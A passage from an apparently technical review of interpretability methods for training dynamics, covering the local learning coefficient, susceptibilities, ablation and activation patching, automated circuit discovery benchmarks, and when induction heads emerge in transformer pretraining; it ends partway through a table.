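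Let w* be the current weights and ℓ the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ℓ(w*) + ε. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings stay within this loss limit even when ε is small.

With a single weight and a loss of w², the acceptable settings range from −√ε to √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is therefore a kind of parameter count in which weights that affect the loss only weakly count for less.

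The coefficient does not measure how steep the valley is. Losses of w² and 100w² have the same coefficient, although the second valley is ten times narrower. An early account of Hoogland and colleagues' work described the coefficient as "basin broadness", but in the final version of their paper they advise against thinking of it that way.

The theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

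nℓ + λ log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 2.00 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 1.99 and a coefficient of 30. Bayesian inference favors the first, simpler solution up to about 20,000 examples, and the second, more accurate one after that. However, networks do not learn by Bayesian inference, and the connection to ordinary training is unproven.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. The estimator is

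λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − ℓ(w*))

where the samples come from around w* and settings with higher loss are exponentially less likely. The factor nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. It works because each direction in which the loss is quadratic adds 1/(2nβ) to the average, and so contributes 1/2 to the estimate.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise. Starting at w*, each step of size s changes the weights by

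Δw = −(s/2) [nβ ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance s

The gradient, computed on a small batch, moves the weights towards low loss, γ pulls them back towards w*, and the noise makes the chain explore other weights. For a two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, with s = 0.001, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. This took about 200 hours on one GPU.

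The estimate diverges if the steps are too large and may not settle before the chain ends if they are too small. If γ is too weak, the chain can escape to weights with a lower loss than w* and produce a negative estimate. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues also checked them at earlier checkpoints. They reused the same random noise at every checkpoint to make the curve smoother.

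*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) checked the estimator on about 300 deep linear networks, whose exact values are known from theory. The right step size varied even between networks of similar size. The sampling chains ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, far longer than is practical at every checkpoint of a language model. The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, but the weights of a network in the middle of training almost never are. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates anyway, and describe the reason as an open problem.

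### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They smoothed the curve of λ̂ and placed a boundary between stages wherever it briefly levelled off. They then used other measurements to find out what changed in each stage.

| Stage | Updates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of adjacent token pairs |
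| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model learns common three- and four-token sequences and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, while λ̂ falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and the benefit from context grows |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five seeds, and LM5 split into further stages in three of them. Curvature-based statistics did worse in a second network, trained on regression problems, revealing only one of the four boundaries.

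The boundaries are less objective than the table suggests, because they depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm, and how flat a stretch must be to count. They also don't mark when the induction circuit began to form. The relevant heads had already started to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed. Nobody has fully explained why the coefficient falls during LM3.

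### Essential dynamics

Essential dynamics tracks training using only the network's outputs. A researcher runs every checkpoint on the same inputs, joins each checkpoint's outputs into one long vector, and finds the few directions along which these vectors vary most. Training then appears as a path through two or three dimensions, and sharp turns suggest a change in what the network is learning.

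The first version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper included such an analysis. The directions it kept accounted for about 70% of the variance, and it linked two turning points to word completion and induction. The final version leaves the analysis out. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for several runs at once.

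Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to read pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule and predict the next output. The training rules came from a fixed list of between one and 32,768 rules, except in one run with an unlimited supply. A network could either learn ridge regression, which is a general method, or memorise the list and work out which rule fits the pairs. The researchers represented each checkpoint as a vector of 8,192 predictions. With lists of intermediate length, the path of these vectors over training bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorised solution. They explain this by the trade-off between loss and λ described above, since ridge regression is simpler but memorising is eventually more accurate.

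Having the two ideal solutions as reference points makes this more convincing than a curve alone. But the plot captures only 27.5% of the variance. Random motion in many dimensions also produces smooth, curved paths under this kind of analysis, with about 61% of the variance in the first direction. A turn in the path is therefore weak evidence of a stage unless it has an independent explanation.

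### Susceptibilities

The statistics above describe the whole network or one kind of component. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called susceptibility, which connects components to data. The term comes from physics, where it means how strongly a material responds to an outside field.

Take a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y that follows a context x. The method jiggles the weights of C with the same kind of sampling as before and records the change in overall loss, φ_C, along with the loss on that token, ℓ_xy. The susceptibility is

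χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where L is the average loss over all data. Suppose three jiggles of a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss on one token by 0, 0.5 and 1. The covariance is positive, so χ is negative, about −0.027. Damage to the head hurts this token more than most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against the token.

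Baker and colleagues computed these values for every head of the same 3-million-parameter transformer. In all four seeds, the second principal component in each layer picked out the heads of the induction circuit. But it accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in one layer and 0.39% in the other. The first component accounted for nearly all the rest, and it mostly reflects whether the network as a whole favours or opposes a token.

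They also compared susceptibilities with the change in each token's loss when a head is removed, and found very little correlation. They take this to mean that the method offers new information. It also means that a large susceptibility is poor evidence that a prediction depends on the head.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked susceptibilities through training. They represented each token in context as a point with 16 coordinates, one per attention head, and used a standard algorithm to flatten the cloud of points for viewing. Between updates 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, the cloud thickened and tokens predictable by induction moved to one side. The second principal component's share of the variance among those tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The average susceptibilities began to change earlier, around update 2,000, and the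 change sped up shortly before update 10,000.

Wang and colleagues also noticed a "fin" that they had not been looking for. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces precede them. This suggests that the model counts spaces, though they have not identified a mechanism and think their tokenizer made the fin more prominent. The overall shape was similar in all four seeds, though different heads were responsible for it.

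*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, but only after training, so it did not measure when any structure appeared. It found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics. About half (50.8%) of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into parts that are rarely active. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling gets harder with size.

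### What a statistic shows without a causal test

One experiment tested the learning coefficient on 20 runs, each with a different seed, of a toy network that squeezes several rarely active inputs through two dimensions. In the textbook account, the effective rank of the network's weights (the counterpart of effective dimension) stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the runs did this. If the rank climbed gradually, a threshold would still identify a point in training, but that point would not mark a sudden event.

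In runs with a clean jump, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But when the experimenter changed how often the inputs were active so that no jump should occur, the coefficient drifted about three times as much as in the standard setup. The network had started to represent individual inputs by around step 700, long before the rank jumped, but the coefficient tracked only the jump in rank.

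This result comes from one tiny network, so it does not overturn the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a transformer trained with five different seeds. But it shows that a change in the coefficient does not always mean a circuit has formed. The coefficient is more useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine, or for confirming a change already seen in another measurement.

A circuit and a capability can appear at exactly the same time without one causing the other, because both may result from something else. To test whether the model uses a structure, researchers can remove it at each checkpoint. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* does this for a set of directions that track how many characters a line contains. Early in training, removing them had no effect on the model's predictions of line breaks. As the structure formed, removing them made those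 predictions increasingly worse.

Baherwani and colleagues tested what was delaying a capability. They took the last checkpoint before a model solved a prompt and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability, so the rest of the network could already largely do its part. They had picked the heads that helped most on that same prompt, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is. In the bit task, they knew the right attention pattern in advance. When they built a preference for it into every head, the network learned the task almost at once, without plateaus.

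The claim that a circuit's formation caused a capability to develop is stronger still. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that testing it requires intervening on the formation itself, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads. They changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the preceding token, which normally requires an earlier head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the lack of information from the preceding token had been the obstacle, but not that induction heads account for all of the in-context learning that followed.

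## Finding the components responsible

Once researchers know when a capability appears, they look for the attention heads, feed-forward layers and connections that produce it. Their methods range from examining only where heads attend, which takes the least work, to retraining the network while controlling part of what it computes, which takes the most.

### Screening heads by where they attend

To find candidate induction heads, researchers score every head on repeated random tokens. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use N = 1,000 tokens and compute

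score = average of Aᵢⱼ over i = N + 1, …, 2N − 1, with j = i − N + 1

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. In the short sequence A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, so the formula takes its attention to position 2, where B is. A head that always attends to the token after the earlier occurrence scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.001.

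This is the prefix-matching score, and the details of how it is computed vary. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model. The two models are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap probably comes from how each team computed the score. A cutoff from one paper may therefore not apply to another.

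A high score shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether any later layer uses its output, so it only makes the head a candidate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found two heads in GPT-2 Small that pass the usual tests for induction heads. In the task the paper studied, however, the output of these heads mainly marks the position where a name first occurred, and later heads use that position.

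### Removing heads

To test a candidate, researchers ablate it and measure how much worse the model gets. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. This can cause damage unrelated to the task, because later layers may rely on the head's average output. Suppose the output along some direction is 5 on average and varies between 4.5 and 5.5 depending on the name in the text. Setting it to zero removes the information about the name, but it also removes the average, which is ten times the largest deviation from it.

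Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across the texts and removes the part that varies, so the choice of texts determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues studied indirect-object identification, the task of completing "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna". One name occurs twice in every such sentence, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name was repeated. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

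Removing any heads may hurt a model, so an ablation needs a control. Crosbie and Shutova compared removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The layers have to match because heads in some layers may be more important in general. In one task, Llama-3-8B saw ten labelled examples and had to tell letter sequences like X H X H from random ones. With no heads removed, it was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

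| Intervention | On 1% of heads | On 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-scoring heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Block only their induction pattern | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Remove random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

Removing random heads lowered performance by up to 11.6 percentage points, a drop that would have been attributed to induction without this control. Blocking the induction pattern leaves the heads in place but prevents them from attending to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This caused most of the drop seen with full removal, which is good evidence that the pattern itself matters.

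Removing attention heads at random isn't always harmful. When Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 random heads from each of eight models, seven of the models gave a higher probability to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The researchers suggest that other heads normally compete with the induction heads. Results for the intact model, the random control and the targeted ablation are therefore worth reporting side by side.

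Some components matter for every task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 has a large influence on the output for any prompt. Removing it would ruin almost any capability, but this doesn't show that the layer is the mechanism for each one. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, correct for this with a "net" score, which is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. If removing a few heads does 90% as much damage to the target task as disabling every head, and 60% as much to the other tasks on average, the net score is 0.3.

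### Backup heads

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some detect that "Tom" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the attention of three "name mover" heads away from "Tom". The name movers then attend to "Anna" from the last position and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, copied "Anna" to the output instead.

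They guessed that the cause was dropout during training, which rewards redundancy. But Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found similar redundancy in a small network trained without dropout. Its second layer had eight heads. Removing the strongest head left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven instead. Testing each head with the others switched off therefore gave a much better measure of what it could do than removing heads one at a time.

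Self-repair of this kind can reverse the ranking of components by measured effect. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When they held components downstream of the intervention at their original values, so that these couldn't compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. But when they built the same precaution into an automated search, holding every eligible component fixed made the results worse for GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the net score for Qwen3.

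### Activation patching

Ablation destroys information, while activation patching moves it from one prompt to another. Zhang and Nanda describe activation patching as taking three runs of the model. The numbers here are invented.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to". The experimenter stores the output of every head. The logit of "Anna" exceeds that of "Tom" by 3.
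2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter changes the second "Tom" to "Anna", so the right answer is now "Tom". The logit of "Anna" minus that of "Tom" is −1.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the experimenter replaces the output of one head with its stored value from the clean run. The difference rises to 2.

The recovery is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

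so the head's output restores 75% of the difference. Repeating the third run for every head gives a map of where the relevant information is. The recoveries need not add up to 100%, since several heads may carry the same information or only work together.

Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that clean-to-corrupted patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while corrupted-to-clean patching tests whether it is necessary. Using both directions helps to show whether two heads are redundant or the model needs both. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both, corrupting one loses the answer and restoring only one does not recover it.

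The result depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In the example, a name comes next in both sentences, so heads that detect this will show no effect. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of key tokens instead of replacing words. When Zhang and Nanda traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak with replaced words. In the name task, noise made one early head appear to harm the answer, although it normally helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend replacing words.

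The choice of metric also affects which components patching finds. GPT-2 Small has two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected both with the logit difference but only one with the probability of the correct name. When that probability is already near zero in the corrupted run, a head that lowers it further barely changes the metric. The logit difference ignores every token except the two names, so it can miss effects on other tokens. Even with word replacement as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, patching one head at a time found only one of the three name movers.

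Wang and colleagues had found the others with a finer method, path patching. Ordinary patching measures all the effects of a head's output, including those that pass through later heads. Path patching replaces the output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits, which passes through no other head. Patching this direct route identified the name movers. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and worked back through the network step by step.

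"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The paper also reports a search for subsets of the circuit whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap was also 87% of the original logit difference, so even this much-studied circuit leaves out a good deal.

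### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used patching with noise to trace facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. They then changed individual facts by editing one of these layers, which seemed to confirm the location.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where patching has the largest effect, and found that they do not. Edits often succeeded in layers far from where patching had located the fact. The paper also tested variants of the editing task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Only one variant showed a relation between patching effect and edit success, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the patching result did.

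The patching results can still be correct. Patching finds where information passes on its way to the output, while an edit only has to override that information, which may be possible from many layers.

Later replies differ on what localisation is useful for. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that it helps when it targets the components that look up a fact. Edits to these components held better across prompt formats, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimised edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

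### Estimating every patch at once

Exact patching takes one run per component. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, but about 32,000 connections between components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is a component's activation and m is the metric, such as the logit difference. A single backward pass on the corrupted run gives the gradient ∂m/∂a for every component. The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one.

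Edge attribution patching does the same for connections. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input.

The approximation fails when the response is strongly curved, as it often is in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a share of 0.99. A patch lowers the first token's score by 10, which cuts its share to 0.004, a change of −0.99. But the slope at a share of 0.99 is only 0.0099, so the approximation gives −10 × 0.0099 ≈ −0.10, about a tenth of the true effect.

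Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate in the example becomes −0.98. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) applies this idea to edges, usually with points between the two prompts' input embeddings. It still scores each edge separately, so backup heads remain a problem.

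### Searching for a whole circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced automated circuit discovery, or ACDC, which removes edges cumulatively instead of scoring each one in an otherwise intact network. The algorithm starts with the full network and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output probabilities change. If the change is below a threshold, the algorithm removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

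In the Greater-Than task, a model must complete a span of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the edges in GPT-2 Small for this task, all of which earlier manual work had found. But the result depends on the threshold and the order in which ACDC tests edges. If two edges are redundant, the algorithm can delete the first because the second still has the same effect, and the resulting circuit then doesn't show the redundancy.

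Other methods give each edge a number that sets how much of it to keep, and train these numbers, called a mask, to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. No search method does best on every task. The method in *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, beat ACDC at recovering the published circuit for indirect-object identification but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

### How the methods rank

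Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare localisation methods on the same models and tasks. For each method, they keep the top 0.1% of edges, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. They replace everything else with activations from a corrupted prompt and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. The first two columns of results below give the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one, so higher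 is better.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, name task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, name task | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (steps between inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

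EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Methods that select whole components did badly, partly because selecting a component also selects all its outgoing edges. Exact edge patching did poorly on two of these three tests, even though it has no approximation error. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the poor results. It also tests one edge at a time, and those effects may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

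*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another kept only edges whose effect had the same sign across resamples of the data. Both teams matched or beat EAP-IG on most of the tests they entered.

The benchmark's second score is the area under the faithfulness curve. The averaging team's circuits for GPT-2 Small scored 2.43 on the name task. An area above 1 means that the circuits often favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they left out parts that oppose it. This is a poor result if the goal is to explain the model as it is.

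Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured how much damage it does to remove a small set of heads. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits, their own search method scored 0.65, exact patching of single heads 0.64, and EAP-IG 0.51. On the net score, EAP-IG fell to 0.29, against 0.47 for exact patching, because it tended to pick the same heads for different tasks. Exact patching's damage score of 0.64 came from ranking heads by signed effect, and it dropped to 0.56 when they ignored the sign.

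The best method therefore depends on whether the aim is to reproduce a behaviour or to disable it. Exact patching of heads takes seconds to minutes on the small networks in most retraining experiments, so there is little reason to approximate it. On Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took 97 minutes for the slowest task, compared with about 15 minutes for the search method.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee the right circuit either. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They attribute this to the replaced signals, which put the remaining components under unfamiliar conditions. Among edited versions of a published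 circuit for Greater-Than, the error rate was 4.4% when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. Some of the reversals may reflect a difference between the two measures, because the test of faithfulness compares whole probability distributions while the test of quality counts matching answers.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that one algorithm found a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness but shared no attention heads with the one Wang and colleagues described. Twelve of its 15 components were feed-forward layers, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their search. Faithfulness tests can also be too lenient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that many studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected components, so a circuit's score can benefit from connections that the method never identified.

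Researchers cannot settle such disputes by checking a known answer because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes, there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer. Benchmarks with known answers use artificial models, which researchers make by compiling a program into weights and then training a new transformer to carry out the same computation.

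Comparing two training runs may not require a complete circuit. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, took the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores from each model before and after a change of training objective. Taking the same number of edges from each model keeps differences in circuit size from distorting the overlap. They treat these edges as a summary of where the scores are highest, not as the full circuit.

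### Using the training history

Saved checkpoints allow tests that can't be run on a finished model alone. For example, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from one checkpoint into the previous one. A head's output is SV, where S holds the share of attention given to each position and V holds the vectors the head can copy. They computed S′V, with S′ from the later checkpoint and V from the earlier one, and left the remaining layers unchanged. This separates the effect of changes in attention from that of changes in the vectors.

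The researchers first discarded heads that were turning into attention sinks, defined as heads whose attention to the first token had risen at every position. They then chose the 16 remaining heads that helped most. Many of the heads with the largest effects were among those discarded. Discarding them makes the result easier to interpret, but it may also hide part of the cause, since a head that stops interfering can help as much as one that learns something useful.

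*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) applies the idea to an untrained network. The experiment took one layer's output at update 5,000, which included information about previous tokens, and copied it into the model at its random starting weights. Some heads in later layers began to show prefix matching although they had learned nothing, and these heads were among the top five for prefix matching at the end of training. A head's prefix-matching score may therefore depend partly on its initial weights.

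Such transplants work because the checkpoints come from the same training run, so each head stays in the same place and the directions in the residual stream stay the same. To compare models from different runs, researchers can use crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for several models.

Patching between checkpoints shows what a network lacked at one moment, but finding out how it would have developed with the missing piece from the start requires retraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to train a reference model and then train a new model from the same initial weights, giving it the reference model's attention patterns on the same texts. The new model has to learn everything else, and its gradients can't alter those patterns.

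Singh and colleagues call their version clamping. At every update, they overwrite certain activations with values they choose, and let the gradients train the rest of the network. For example, they force a head in the first layer to attend to the previous token from the first update. If the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, at least part of the cause must be in what the network still has to learn.

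A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose a network must learn three numbers whose product is 1, with loss

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

The gradient for a is −bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, its size is about 0.01, and learning is very slow because each number is useful only once the others have grown. Clamping b and c at 1 makes the gradient for a 90 times larger, at 0.9, and the plateau disappears. Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of an induction circuit in this way and divided it into three parts that delay each other's learning.

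Clamping gives the most direct evidence about causes during training, but the experimenter must already know which computation to supply and what its ideal output is. A faster start also doesn't prove that the clamped part was the slowest to develop in normal training, since supplying any one of several interdependent parts can speed up the others. Singh and colleagues used a two-layer network without feed-forward layers. In a large language model, each clamp would require another training run.

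## How batch size, context length and data affect induction heads

Induction heads can form quickly. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, the heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which was 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, at a similar level in small and large models.

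The transition also made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a model was much better after the transition at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It was worse at predicting the first "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". But Xu saw induction build up gradually in some models with about 1 billion active parameters.

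One-layer models never formed induction heads and had no bump. In the experiment that gave them in-context learning by adding information about the preceding token to the keys, Olsson and colleagues replaced each key kⱼ with

s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1.

In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, and had only about 15 checkpoints per run for them. They also raised the possibility that when induction heads form, models are learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other abilities at the same time.

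### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should continue with "Cairo". An induction head can't copy "Cairo" because the word isn't in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

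Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads score fairly high as both types, so they repeated the test while leaving the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. In all but the smallest models, however, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues' evidence therefore applies to that difference in loss, and much less to few-shot learning.

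In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested whether few-shot learning needs the induction transition. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the usual text but left out the loss on every token that induction could predict, 31.7% of the total. At update 5,000, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 93.5% accuracy, so the drop in copying came from which tokens they left out. Only one head in the first model ever had a prefix-matching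 score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model.

The new model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that call for new answers, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the new model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. These results are good evidence that few-shot learning does not require the abrupt transition. However, the main comparison uses one seed, and some weak prefix matching remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small contribution from induction.

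### A formula for the time of onset

Other researchers have reported that induction heads begin to form after as few as 64 million tokens, far earlier than Olsson and colleagues' window. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider explain much of this variation in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models from scratch on 1 billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, since a single standard layer can do induction only if its vectors are exponentially wider. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences at a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, and also studied six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion.

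The onset is the point where the best prefix-matching score in the model starts to rise. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, the fitted number of updates at onset is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens at onset is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. At a context length of 1,024 and a batch size of 16, the formula gives 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates before induction heads appear. Each update has 16,384 tokens, for a total of 46 million. At a batch size of 512, the formula gives about 780 updates and 407 million tokens. With the larger batch, the heads therefore appear after 3.6 times fewer updates but almost 9 times as many tokens.

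A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so each update is more useful, but a batch with 32 times as much text makes each update less than 32 times as useful. By the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each. The table compares their average onsets with the formula.

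| Batch size | Context length | Updates, formula | Updates, measured | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
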